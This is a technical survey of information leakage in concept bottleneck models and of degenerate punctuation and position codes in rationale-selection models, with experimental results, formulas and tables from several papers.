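Margeloiu and colleagues also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg. This is weak evidence against joint training, because the independent model's maps looked the same even though its concept network, g, was trained without the species error. They suspect that existing saliency methods may be unsuited to the task. The concept labels may also be a cause. The majority vote gives every bird of a species the same attribute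 labels, so g can learn to infer leg color from anything that identifies the species, even when it is trained without the species error.

### Leakage under sequential training

Leakage can occur even when g is trained and frozen before f starts to learn. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Both concepts were therefore false for every image, so their true values gave no information about whether a digit was odd, and a predictor using them should have been right half the time. But when they trained g on the concepts alone, froze it, and trained f on its scores, f reached 69 per cent accuracy.

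The extra information comes from the images. A classifier's score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no, so inputs on the same side can have different scores. A 9 may look more like a 4 than a 0 does and so receive a slightly higher "is a 4" score, although both scores round to "no". In this set of digits, an image's position along the direction of greatest variation was enough to predict odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with that position, so f could recover part of that information from the score.

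Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, reduced the effect to four clusters of points on a plane. A roughly horizontal line separates the points with the concept from those without it. On each side, the cluster for one label lies about one unit from the line and the cluster for the other label about two units. The concept alone says nothing about the label. But if the score is the logistic function of a point's height above the line, the cluster centres receive these values:

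| Height above the line | Score | Rounded concept |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | Absent |
| −1 | 0.27 | Absent |
| 1 | 0.73 | Present |
| 2 | 0.88 | Present |

All four rounded answers are correct, and each cluster has its own score. A later model only has to learn which scores go with which label. In the experiment, a classifier that used the labels of the three nearest training scores was right 85.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 49.5 per cent when Lockhart and colleagues rounded the scores first. When they repeated the experiment on odd and even digits, accuracy was 67.3 per cent with the original scores and 50.5 per cent with rounded ones.

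The concepts don't even need to mean anything. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random planes through the space of images and used the side on which an image fell as a concept. With one such concept, the scores predicted odd or even 59 per cent of the time and the true yes-or-no values 56 per cent. With 100 concepts, the figures were 92 and 78 per cent, and a network that read the pixels directly reached 99. Enough scores together preserve most of the image. (The 78 per cent also shows that many yes-or-no values can carry unintended information, so rounding is not a complete remedy.)

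The amount of leakage depends on design choices unrelated to the concepts. In another of their tests, a predictor given the true values of three concepts was right 74.5 per cent of the time, and a sequential model reached 95.9 per cent. When the researchers converted the same scores to values between 0 and 1, accuracy dropped to 89.5 per cent. A doctor who finds that a "tremor" score predicts Parkinson's disease therefore can't conclude that tremors predict it, because the score may reflect other features of the recording.

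Sequential and joint training leak for different reasons. In a sequential model, the extra information is a by-product of learning the concepts, and f uses whatever happens to help predict the label. In a joint model, the error in predicting the label also changes g, so that g supplies information f lacks. Mahinpei and colleagues built a task that shows how much a joint model can leak. Each example has three independent yes-or-no properties, and the label is "yes" if at least two of them hold. They trained a joint model with concept labels for only two of the properties.

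The true values of those two properties determine the answer when they agree, but leave "yes" and "no" equally likely when they differ. The best possible accuracy is therefore 75 per cent, and the best possible AUC is 0.875. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" case ranks above a randomly chosen "no" case, with ties counting half. The joint model reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two scores predicted the missing third property with an AUC of about 0.75, where a clean score would give 0.5. Each also predicted its own concept with an AUC of at least 0.97, so a check of concept quality would have shown almost nothing wrong.

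### Measuring leakage

Tests against an oracle can't locate leakage in individual scores, and they fail when the concepts determine the label. Parisini and colleagues therefore turned their definitions of leakage into two measures. The *concepts-task leakage* of concept i is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\max\left(0,\;\frac{I(\hat c_i;y)-I(c_i;y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

Dividing by the entropy H(y) expresses the extra information as a share of the total uncertainty about the label. In the earlier task, where the label is "yes" if at least one of two concepts holds, a true concept carries 0.31 bits about the label and a perfect copy of the label carries 0.81 bits. A score that perfectly copied the label would therefore have a concepts-task leakage of (0.81 − 0.31)/0.81, or about 0.62.

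*Interconcept leakage* compares how much two scores reveal about each other with how much the true concepts do. The first step is to rescale the mutual information of any two variables a and b by their entropies:

$$R(a,b)=\frac{I(a;b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

The leakage is the amount by which R is higher for the scores than for the true concepts, with a negative difference counted as zero:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\max\big(0,\;R(\hat c_i,\hat c_j)-R(c_i,c_j)\big)$$

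Here i and j must be different concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's wording of the definition uses the same concept on both sides, but no score can meet that condition because nothing carries more information about a concept than its true value. For a whole model, Parisini and colleagues average the first measure over all concepts and the second over all pairs.

Scores are continuous, so these quantities cannot be calculated by counting cases. Parisini and colleagues use a nearest-neighbour estimate. For each example, it finds the distance to the kth closest example on both variables together, then counts how many examples fall within that distance on each variable alone. The more closely related the variables are, the fewer examples are generally close on one but far apart on the other, so the counts are smaller and the estimate of mutual information is higher. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept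 Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead places a smooth bump around each observed score and sums the bumps to estimate the distribution. That estimate has a gradient, so training can use it to reduce leakage directly.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure what all the scores together add to all the true concepts:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

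*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already defined leakage in the same way. To estimate it, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts and the scores. They adjust both classifiers so that the predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are correct. The estimated leakage is the first classifier's average log loss minus the second's, so losses of 1.0 and 0.9 bits give an estimate of 0.1 bits. On synthetic data with a known source of leakage, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced it. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for true mutual information and reflects errors in the classifiers.

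The two measures can disagree. If the true concepts determine the label, H(y | c) is zero, so the measure used by Makonnen and colleagues is also zero, even if every score is a copy of the label. The concepts-task measure would detect those copies, but because it is computed on one score at a time, it can miss information that only a combination of scores reveals. A badly learned score can also lose legitimate information about the label while gaining some it should not have, and the two changes can cancel out.

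Parisini and colleagues compared their leakage measures with the accuracy that models lost when true concept values replaced the scores. Across bird models, the correlation was 0.72 for concepts-task leakage and 0.67 for interconcept leakage. The correlations were weaker for a set of skin-lesion images, at 0.49 and 0.41. Raising λ reduced leakage but never to zero, and when λ was above about 10, the models often failed to learn the label properly. The lowest leakage they could reach was higher when the scores were logits than when they were probabilities.

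Missing concepts raised leakage in 14 of the 15 settings compared, and a label predictor too simple for the task raised it in seven of nine. If f can only add up weighted scores but the label depends on a more complicated combination of concepts, joint training can make g compute part of that combination and put the result in the scores. Leakage can therefore arise even when the list of concepts is complete.

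### Leakage that the prediction does not use

A high measurement shows that the scores contain information, but not that the label predictor uses it, and a low measurement doesn't show that the predictor uses the concepts at all. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) give examples of both in *Measuring What Matters*. They generated pictures of two types of fictional robot, using a known rule to assign the type from body parts such as the head, mouth and feet. The rule depends on whether the feet are pointy or flat. In one version of the task, the concept list instead names the six specific foot shapes in the training data, and 40 per cent of the test robots have a shape not on the list.

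They measured leakage in four designs on this version. The plain concept bottleneck model gives its label predictor one score per concept. The concept embedding model (CEM) learns a "present" vector and an "absent" vector for each concept and gives its label predictor a blend of the two. ProbCBM represents each concept as a probability distribution over vectors. ECBM encodes the image once and uses that encoding to detect the concepts and predict the label.

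The researchers also tested how much each model depended on information beyond the concepts. They intervened with the model's own answers, rounded to yes or no. This changes no concept value, so a prediction based only on those values should stay the same.

| Model | Concepts-task leakage | Interconcept leakage | Change in accuracy with its own rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points |
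| CEM | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points |
| ProbCBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points |

The leakage figures come from a single training run of each model, so small differences between them mean little. The changes in accuracy are averages over ten runs and cover only the robots on which the researchers intervened.

In the plain model, the average score carried extra information worth about 5 per cent of the uncertainty about the robot's type. Joint training can't be the cause, because Skirzyński and colleagues fitted the label predictor to the true concept values. The extra information also seems not to have influenced the predictions, since rounding removed it without changing accuracy. CEM and ProbCBM had about twice as much leakage and relied on it heavily. The figure for CEM may be too low. Parisini and colleagues warn that measurements on its concept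 probabilities reveal little about how interpretable it is, because its label predictor uses the vectors. They also note that removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts from a CEM's training left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

ECBM had almost no leakage because, until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image and does not need the concept scores. Its scores can be free of hidden information and still play no part in the decision, which is the bypassing described earlier. When someone intervenes, ECBM predicts from the concepts instead, and its accuracy falls even if the intervention only repeats its own concept predictions.

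Sequential training can also produce a model that depends on leakage. When concept labels are unavailable, developers sometimes use a separate model to score how well an image matches each concept's name, then fit a label predictor to those scores. Skirzyński and colleagues trained such a model on 25 bird species. It identified 85 per cent of the test birds, but only 45 per cent after they corrected every concept. The same corrections improved a model trained on human concept labels from 40 to 71 per cent. These results come from one run. Some of the loss may also have a cause other than leakage, because the corrections set each score to an extreme value, which can produce combinations that the label predictor rarely saw in training. On the robots, however, a model of the same type lost 11 points when the researchers replaced its scores with its own rounded answers, and 15 when they used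 the true ones. Most of that loss therefore came from replacing the exact scores, whether or not the new values were correct.

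## Training concepts apart from the label

The strictest separation combines independent training with yes-or-no concept values, so the label error never reaches the concept network g, and the label predictor f never learns to use an exact score. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, call this a hard model. To classify a new photograph, it draws many complete sets of yes-or-no values from g's probabilities, passes each set to f and averages the answers. This approximates

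$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{c} p(c\mid x)\,p(y\mid c)$$

If g gives "black wings" a probability of 0.98 instead of 0.88, more of the sampled birds have black wings, and nothing else changes.

Sequential training also keeps the label error from affecting g, as would a stop-gradient between the two networks. But neither fully separates the concepts from the label if f trains on g's exact scores, because those scores can help predict the label even when the label error has no effect on g. This happened with the digits that included no 4s or 5s.

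### Rounding and uncertainty

Rounding the scores closes this route, but it also hides how certain g is. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which that certainty helps predict the label. Among examples with one label, the concept is easy to recognise. Among examples with the other label, those with and without the concept overlap, so no classifier can tell them apart. An uncertain score therefore points to the second label. A predictor using exact scores was right 99.7 per cent of the time, compared with 51.9 per cent for one using rounded scores.

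Their compromise is to run g many times on the same input, randomly switching off some of g's units each time, and to average the rounded answers. This brought accuracy on that dataset back to 95.2 per cent. Accuracy stayed at chance on the four clusters described earlier, where certainty should not help. Averaging the exact scores instead gave 83.7 per cent there, so that version still leaked.

Lockhart and colleagues consider the recovered accuracy a legitimate use of uncertainty. But if the groups in their dataset are the same size, the true concept carries no information about the label, so a score that predicts the label has leakage by the formal definition. Whether this leakage is a fault depends on whether the model's uncertainty is an acceptable reason for a decision.

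Even in a hard model, concepts may not mean what their names suggest, since g can still predict leg colour from the species. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that irrelevant yes-or-no concepts can pass on unintended information, as Mahinpei and colleagues' random planes did. Neither case is necessarily leakage in the formal sense, because the true concept values can carry the same information.

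### The price of hard concepts

Havasi and colleagues compared hard models with models that use exact scores on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task is to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, to which each of 22 concepts can add points. For example, severe hypotension adds three points and mild fever adds one. In both tasks the true concepts determine the label, so missing concepts cannot explain a loss of accuracy. The table gives percentages. A case counts under "all concepts" only if the model gets every concept right, which is much stricter than the average over concepts that Koh and colleagues used.

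| Model | Hospital: all concepts | Hospital: label | Birds: all concepts | Birds: label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, exact scores | 38.7 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 72.8 |
| Sequential, exact scores | 38.7 | 47.6 | 46.1 | 73.9 |
| Joint, λ = 1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 75.4 |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 82.7 |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 0.1 | 82.1 |
| Hard | 38.7 | 46.6 | 68.0 | 79.5 |
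| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0 | 48.5 | 81.4 | 81.7 |

The plain hard model's label accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the best joint model's on the hospital records and 3.2 points lower on the birds. Havasi and colleagues attribute this to g, which predicts each concept separately. Suppose a photograph leaves it equally likely that an animal has fur or scales. Separate draws then give the animal both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter. A label predictor trained on exact scores can learn to allow for this, but one trained on true values has no such animals in its training data.

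An *autoregressive* model avoids impossible combinations by predicting the concepts in sequence, each from the input and the concepts already chosen:

$$p(c\mid x)=\prod_{k} p(c_k\mid x,\,c_1,\dots,c_{k-1})$$

Once the model has drawn "fur", it can make "scales" very unlikely. Corrections also affect concepts drawn earlier. If a user confirms "scales", the model gives less weight to samples in which it had drawn "fur". This version had the highest label accuracy on the hospital records and came within a point of the best joint model on the bird data. Training the bird model took about four and a half hours on one processor, compared with less than an hour for the models with exact scores.

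The bird results probably overstate the advantage of the hard models. The independent model got every concept right for 48 per cent of the birds and the plain hard model for 68 per cent, but leakage cannot explain this gap because both models train g on the same concept loss. The hard model trained for two and a half times as many passes through the data and had a larger label predictor. On the hospital records, where both trained for the same number of passes, their concept accuracy was identical. The harm from the label error is clearer within the joint models, where lowering λ from 1 to 0.01 reduced concept accuracy on both tasks.

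Havasi and colleagues also tested the models with interventions, which replace a predicted concept score with the true value. This removes any information the score carried beyond the concept, so a model that relied on that information should get worse. The sequential and joint models quickly lost accuracy as the number of interventions grew. The independent and hard models improved, and the autoregressive model did best on both tasks.

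### A side channel for missing concepts

When the concepts do not determine the label, no improvement to g can make up for what is missing. Havasi and colleagues therefore let g produce a second set of yes-or-no values, z, which have no labels and which f receives alongside the concepts. Training maximises

$$\log p(c\mid x)+\log \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[p(y\mid c,z)\big]$$

The second term uses the true value of c, not g's prediction, so g can improve f's label predictions only through z. Hiding label information in the concept predictions therefore cannot reduce the label error. The separation is incomplete, though, because the same network produces the concepts and z, and the label error still adjusts any layers they share.

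This detail matters more than the extra capacity. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled unit to their joint model for the task with three properties, hoping that it would learn the missing property. It did not learn it reliably, and the two labelled scores each still predicted the missing property with an AUC of almost 0.7. Because f trained on the scores themselves in that model, the label error could push the missing information into any of the three units.

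When Havasi and colleagues removed concepts from their two datasets, the side channel made up the difference in accuracy between the hard model and the joint one. They can also switch it off. A small network learns to guess z from the concepts alone, and f uses the guess instead of the real z. Accuracy then falls to that of a model without a side channel. Comparing the two modes gives an estimate of how complete the concept list is:

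$$\text{completeness}=\frac{I(y;c)}{I(y;c,x)}$$

A completeness of 1 means that the concepts contain all the information about the label that is in the input. On the bird photographs, completeness reached 1 before the accuracy of predictions from true concepts stopped rising. Some true concept values, such as the colour of a belly that faces away from the camera, help to identify the species even though the photograph does not show them.

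*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* objects that side channels sacrifice both interpretability and the ability to intervene. The experiments do not support the objection about intervention for this design. With the side channel, corrections worked as well on the hospital records as in a model trained on every concept, and almost as well on the birds unless only one or two groups of concepts remained. The objection about interpretability still holds, since nothing ensures that z has a meaning a person would recognise.

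### Looser separations

Autoregressive models are slow to use because they sample one concept after another. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead learn a joint normal distribution over all the logits, which made predictions about 15 times faster. For each photograph, the network predicts a mean logit for every concept and a covariance for every pair. If a user's correction moves the logit of concept i by some amount, the expected logit of concept j moves by that amount times

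$$\frac{\Sigma_{ji}}{\Sigma_{ii}}$$

where Σ is the covariance matrix. Suppose the logit for "yellow primary colour" has a variance of 4 and a covariance of 2 with the logit for "yellow crown". A correction that raises the first by 3 then raises the second by 1.5.

The label predictor f receives only zeros and ones, so it can't use the exact scores from the concept predictor g. But the two are trained jointly, and the label error still reaches g because a smooth approximation replaces the yes-or-no choice in the backward pass. If reporting "no" for an unclear wing feature would help f name the species, the label error pushes g towards "no", and only the concept loss counteracts it. In principle, 112 yes-or-no values can distinguish far more than 200 species.

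Vandenhirtz and colleagues report 69.9 per cent accuracy on the birds for this model and 69.2 per cent for an autoregressive model with an independently trained label predictor. On CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday images, the figures were 71.7 and 68.9 per cent. Their model also gained more from the first few corrections, but the autoregressive model matched or overtook it once users had corrected nearly all the concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this to independent training.

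Another approach leaves the leakage in the scores and restricts which decisions can use it. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* starts with a decision tree trained on true concept values. Each path is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends at a group of examples the tree does not divide further. A second tree may then divide that group using the exact probabilities of the concepts on its path. Both trees have the same minimum group size, so any new division must come from the exact probabilities, and its information gain measures the leakage in bits.

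In one example, the first tree could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the second did so by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70 per cent. A user can see that this decision uses more than the yes-or-no concepts, and can choose to ignore the extra step.

Containing leakage this way gives up most of the accuracy that leakage could provide. With 45 of the 112 bird concepts, the first tree was right 46.5 per cent of the time and the extended tree 47.4 per cent. A tree that could use exact probabilities anywhere reached 55.6 per cent, and an ordinary network 84.4 per cent. Extending the tree with scores from a jointly trained model raised accuracy to about 56.5 per cent, but the label error then also trains g, so a question about the breast-pattern score may no longer concern the breast. On a task with handwritten digits, dividing one group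 further yielded 0.23 bits with sequentially trained scores and 0.97 bits with jointly trained ones.

### The case for leakage

Separation therefore does little harm when the concepts are complete, but a lot when they are not. Espinosa Zarlenga expects most real concept lists to be incomplete, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. He concludes that developers should control where the extra information goes instead of trying to eliminate it.

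Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. *Sufficiency* requires the parts of the representation that a correction leaves alone, R, to contain everything about the label that the concepts lack. *Localisation* requires the information about each concept to stay in the part that a correction replaces. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint loss, the task loss with every concept set to its true value. For a model with concept scores ĉ and extra unlabelled units r, the total is

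$$L_Y\big(f(\hat c,r),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}(\hat c_j,c_j)+\lambda_{\text{int}}\,L_Y\big(f(c,r),y\big)$$

In the last term, true values overwrite the scores, so anything hidden in the scores is lost and only the extra units can supply what the concepts lack. If f is flexible enough and the loss is cross-entropy, the lowest value that this term can reach is

$$H(Y\mid C,R)=H(Y\mid C)-I(Y;R\mid C)$$

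The data fix H(Y | C), so minimising the term maximises the information about the label that R adds to the concepts, which accounts for sufficiency. Localisation has no such proof, but Espinosa Zarlenga expects it because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the true concept that f already receives is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. This method separates the concepts from the label less than Havasi and colleagues' side channel does, because the first term still sends the label error to the concept scores.

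The main experiment used 22 concepts from 7 randomly chosen groups of bird attributes, out of 28. An independent model with only these concepts identified 47.6 per cent of the birds. A hybrid model with 500 extra units and the new term identified 73.3 per cent, and its concept predictions were almost as good as the independent model's, with an average AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. After several corrections, the hybrid model was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Corrections had little effect on a hybrid model of this size without the new term.

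### Whether corrections can be trusted

Critics object that leakage makes interventions unpredictable, because a correction may also change hidden information. The experiments show that this is not inevitable, since the new term restored the benefit of corrections in several designs and on other image datasets. But the term works well only if corrections leave the extra information intact. A plain joint model has no extra units to hold that information, so each correction overwrites some of what the model relies on. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 attributes, plain joint models lost accuracy when corrections began, even with the new term.

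Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, have since shown in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that the two conditions are not enough. They prove that even when a model meets localisation exactly and sufficiency as closely as one likes, correcting a concept can still increase the expected error by any amount.

Correcting a concept can do harm. Suppose a bird belongs to species A if it has black wings or a red bill but not both, and only wing colour is a labelled concept. The two features are independent, and each is equally likely to be present or absent. The extra units carry the bill colour and a copy of the model's own answer about the wings. The bill colour supplies everything the concept lacks, so sufficiency holds. Wing colour alone gives no information about the species, and the wing score adds none once the copy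 is known, so localisation holds too. In ordinary use the score and its copy always agree, and training never determines what f does when they differ. Correcting a mistake about the wings changes the score but not the copy, so f may then return anything.

The new term would fix this example, because it trains f on true concepts together with the extra units. But it covers only the case in which every concept is correct, and a user faced with dozens of concepts will correct only a few. Verghese and colleagues found that the term reduced the harm from full corrections but did not reliably prevent harm from partial ones, especially when the concepts are incomplete. They add a second term that applies a penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the loss. Using both terms made harmful partial corrections substantially rarer and milder without reducing concept or label accuracy. However,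 they define harm as an average over the data, so a correction that is safe on average can still worsen the decision about a particular patient.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out a more basic difficulty. Standard models learn to read a concept from an internal score, or logit, but never learn which score a given concept should produce, so developers have to choose one. Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the training logits for "present" and the 5th for "absent". Vandenhirtz and colleagues note that the model's own logit may already be more extreme, so confirming that a concept is present can lower its score. Hard models avoid the problem because the label predictor f trains on the same zeros and ones that a user supplies.

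The experiments don't answer the objection that leakage lets the model use shortcuts, such as a bird's usual background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts the concern but replies that shortcuts affect neural networks in general. However, concept bottlenecks gave some protection when Koh and colleagues shuffled the backgrounds, and unlabelled units trained on the species error can encode the background again. On a dataset of scenes with only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75 per cent of the extra units during training to keep them from memorising examples.

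### Correcting a model and reading its reasons

Another objection is that readers can no longer reconstruct the decision from the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga's closest test of this compares the weights that the label predictors give their inputs. For each species, the hybrid model's five most heavily weighted inputs included on average 4.3 of the independent model's five most important concepts. Two independent models with different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid model without the new term shared only 2.0 with the independent one. The hybrid model therefore ranks the listed concepts much as a model with little leakage does. But its prediction also depends on 500 unnamed units, and many small weights can together have more effect than the five largest.

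Espinosa Zarlenga replies that with an incomplete list, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This conflates explaining a bird's species with explaining the model's answer. If the list omits bill colour, the concepts cannot explain why a bird belongs to its species. In a hard model they still explain why the model gave its answer, right or wrong, because f used nothing else. The hybrid model gains about 26 points of accuracy, but its concepts alone no longer explain its answers.

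An intervention tests how f responds when someone supplies a concept, so a successful correction does not show that the original decision came from that concept. Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments takes an otherwise ordinary network, assigns 22 of its units to the bird concepts, and trains it with the new term but without any loss for predicting concepts. Replacing those units with true values then improves the network's predictions. However, the units' own values have an average AUC of only 0.81 as concept scores, and the network can base its answer on many other units.

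Havasi and colleagues built a switch into their side channel. The model is more accurate with the channel on, but its concepts then explain only part of the answer, whereas they account for all of it when the channel is off. If the answer changes when a doctor turns the channel off, something outside the listed concepts was decisive for that patient.

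## How selector and predictor come to share a code

Without labels for the right words, Lei and colleagues relied on penalties for long and scattered selections to shape the rationale. If M is the selector's mask, f(Z) the predictor's output for the rationale Z = M ⊙ X, and y the true rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, training minimizes the expected value of

$$\big(f(Z)-y\big)^2+\lambda_1\sum_t M_t+\lambda_2\sum_t |M_t-M_{t-1}|$$

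Here λ₁ is the penalty for each word kept, and λ₂ is the penalty for each switch between keeping and dropping. Lei and colleagues set λ₂ to twice λ₁ when they tested the quality of the rationales. Keeping the six words "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" in the middle of a review then adds 10λ₁ to the loss, including 4λ₁ for the two switches. Six words scattered through the review would add 30λ₁, and a single comma adds 5λ₁. With λ₁ = 0.0003, the middle of the three values they tried, the phrase adds 0.003. An error of half a star out of five adds 0.01, so the phrase is worth keeping if it makes the predicted rating noticeably more accurate.

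### Training through a yes-or-no choice

The selector gives each word a probability of being kept. The cost of one particular mask has no slope with respect to the selector's parameters, but the expected cost over all masks does. A review of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks, which is far too many to add up, so Lei and colleagues use the policy gradient, which needs only a few sampled masks:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]=\sum_M \text{cost}(M)\,\nabla p(M\mid X)=\mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(M)\,\nabla\log p(M\mid X)\big]$$

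Suppose a text has one word, which the selector keeps with probability p, and the loss is 0.2 if it keeps the word and 0.5 if it drops it. The expected loss is 0.5 − 0.3p, with a slope of −0.3. A sample that keeps the word contributes 0.2/p to the estimate of this slope, and a sample that drops it contributes −0.5/(1 − p). Weighted by how often each occurs, these contributions average −0.3, so training raises p. The predictor can be trained without such an estimate, because an ordinary backward pass works for whatever words it received.

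*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) kept this design but sampled with the Gumbel-softmax technique to make training faster and more stable. The technique adds random noise to the scores for "keep" and "drop" and uses a smooth approximation to picking the larger one. Under both methods, the selector learns how useful a word is from the current predictor's error. If the predictor has not yet learned to use a phrase, keeping that phrase does not reduce the error, however good a reason it is.

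The method can work well. On about 1,000 beer reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about, 96 per cent of the words selected to explain the appearance rating came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95 per cent for smell and 80 per cent for palate (how the beer feels in the mouth). An attention model, which gives every word a weight instead of keeping or dropping it, scored 81, 88 and 65 per cent. This test checks only whether the words come from the right sentence, so a comma from that sentence would also count as correct.

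### What the mask guarantees

If the mask drops a word, changing that word while holding the mask fixed cannot change the prediction. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, call this property *certification of exclusion*. Attention models lack it, because a word with a low weight can still have a large effect.

The guarantee depends on holding the mask fixed. Suppose a selector keeps only a comma from any review that contains the word "gross" and only a period from any other. Deleting "gross" changes what the selector keeps, and so may change the prediction, although the predictor never saw "gross". *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) makes the usual claim that the selected words were responsible for the classification. That claim therefore holds for the predictor but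 not for the whole system.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* that a selector can contain a complete classifier, choose words to match that classifier's answer, and in effect control what the predictor learns. They compare the rationale to the last internal layer of an image classifier. The final decision depends only on that layer, but people rarely accept the layer as an explanation because the network that computes it is opaque.

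Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, point out that a degenerate rationale can use position as its code as well as punctuation. In their smallest example, the selector keeps the first word of a text when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1. The rationale is one word long and predicts the label perfectly, whatever the two words are. As long as dropped words leave visible gaps, the information in Z splits into two parts:

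$$I(Y;Z)=I(Y;M)+I(Y;Z\mid M)$$

The training objective rewards only the sum of I(Y; M), the information that the position of the kept words gives about the label, and I(Y; Z | M), the information that the words themselves add. If the two labels are equally common, the position of the word in this example carries one bit and the word adds nothing.

### A comma for one class and a period for the other

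Closing the gaps would hide the position, but the punctuation code that Chang and colleagues describe would still work. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and every review contains both commas and periods, so the presence of a comma gives no information about the label.

If the selector identifies every label correctly, the mark it keeps carries the full bit of information about the label. If the selector is right 87 per cent of the time, so is the system, because the predictor only passes on the selector's answer. A reader can see from the mark which label the selector chose, but not why it chose it.

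Under the penalties above, the code incurs half the penalty of the phrase about the ruby colour. It also adds no error of its own, whereas one phrase is rarely enough to determine a rating. Better optimization would therefore not remove the code.

The code can form only if the selector can predict the label, so it forms more easily when the selector is more capable. Yu and colleagues tested this in 2019 by also giving the selector the label that a separate classifier predicted from the whole review. The table compares this version with the original method on the appearance of beers, in percentages. Precision is the share of selected words that people had marked as relevant, and recall is the share of marked words that the selector selected.

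| Selector's input | Label accuracy, 10% of words kept | Precision | Label accuracy, 20% of words kept | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | 82.1 | 86.1 | 83.9 | 80.0 |
| Review and predicted label | 87.1 | 68.4 | 87.5 | 59.6 |

A classifier given the full reviews was right 87.6 per cent of the time. The extra input thus recovered nearly all the accuracy lost by using rationales, but the rationales got worse.

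In a second test, Yu and colleagues used shorter texts that discussed only appearance, limited rationales to an average of eight words, and trained a separate classifier on the unselected words. This classifier was right 74.6 per cent of the time with the original selector, 85.8 per cent with the label-aware one, and 83.1 per cent with random selection. The label-aware selector had therefore left more evidence in the discarded text than random selection did, yet its predictor was right 87.0 per cent of the time. For a review that compares a beer to swamp water, the label-aware selector's rationale was ". looks", "no" and "no".

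A two-way label is especially easy to encode, because two symbols are enough. Lei and colleagues predicted ratings on a continuous scale, which gives the selector more detailed feedback. When Yu and colleagues repeated that version of the task and kept 10 per cent of the words, precision was 90.1 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for the two-way label.

### Colour words in beer reviews

Yu and colleagues also tried to produce degeneration in the original method, without giving the selector a predicted label. They again used the texts about appearance and counted any score above 0.5 as positive. They penalized any rationale that had more than three separate pieces or contained more than 20 per cent of the words.

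Under these limits, the selector tended to keep colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". It kept only "dark-brown/black color" from a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing" (the foam left on the glass). Most descriptions of a beer's appearance begin with its colour, so the selector could find a colour word in nearly every review. Yu and colleagues suggest that the selector and predictor had come to use some colours to signal positive reviews and others to signal negative ones.

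| System | Accuracy on held-out reviews |
|---|---|
| Classifier with the full text | 82.3% |
| Original method, selecting colour words | 76.4% |
| Yu and colleagues' method, which also penalizes evidence left outside the rationale | 80.4% |

The drop from 82.3 to 76.4 per cent suggests that the colour code fitted the training reviews better than new ones. It also shows that a degenerate system does not have to be highly accurate in practice, even if the ideal comma code could be.

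This is suggestive evidence of a code, and Yu and colleagues call the colour words a clue. But colour might also be a real, if weak, reason for a rating, since drinkers may prefer the look of dark beers. Replacing a review's colour word with another and checking whether the selector kept the new word would have helped to separate the two explanations. The accuracies are also hard to judge because the labels were unbalanced, so always guessing the more common one would score above 50 per cent.

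*Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports clearer cases. Most training runs of its network degenerated, usually into a position code in which the selector eventually kept the first sentence for one class and some other sentence for the other. To avoid using such a model, the researchers compared where rationales fell for each class and rejected any version in which the two distributions differed by more than 20 per cent at any position.

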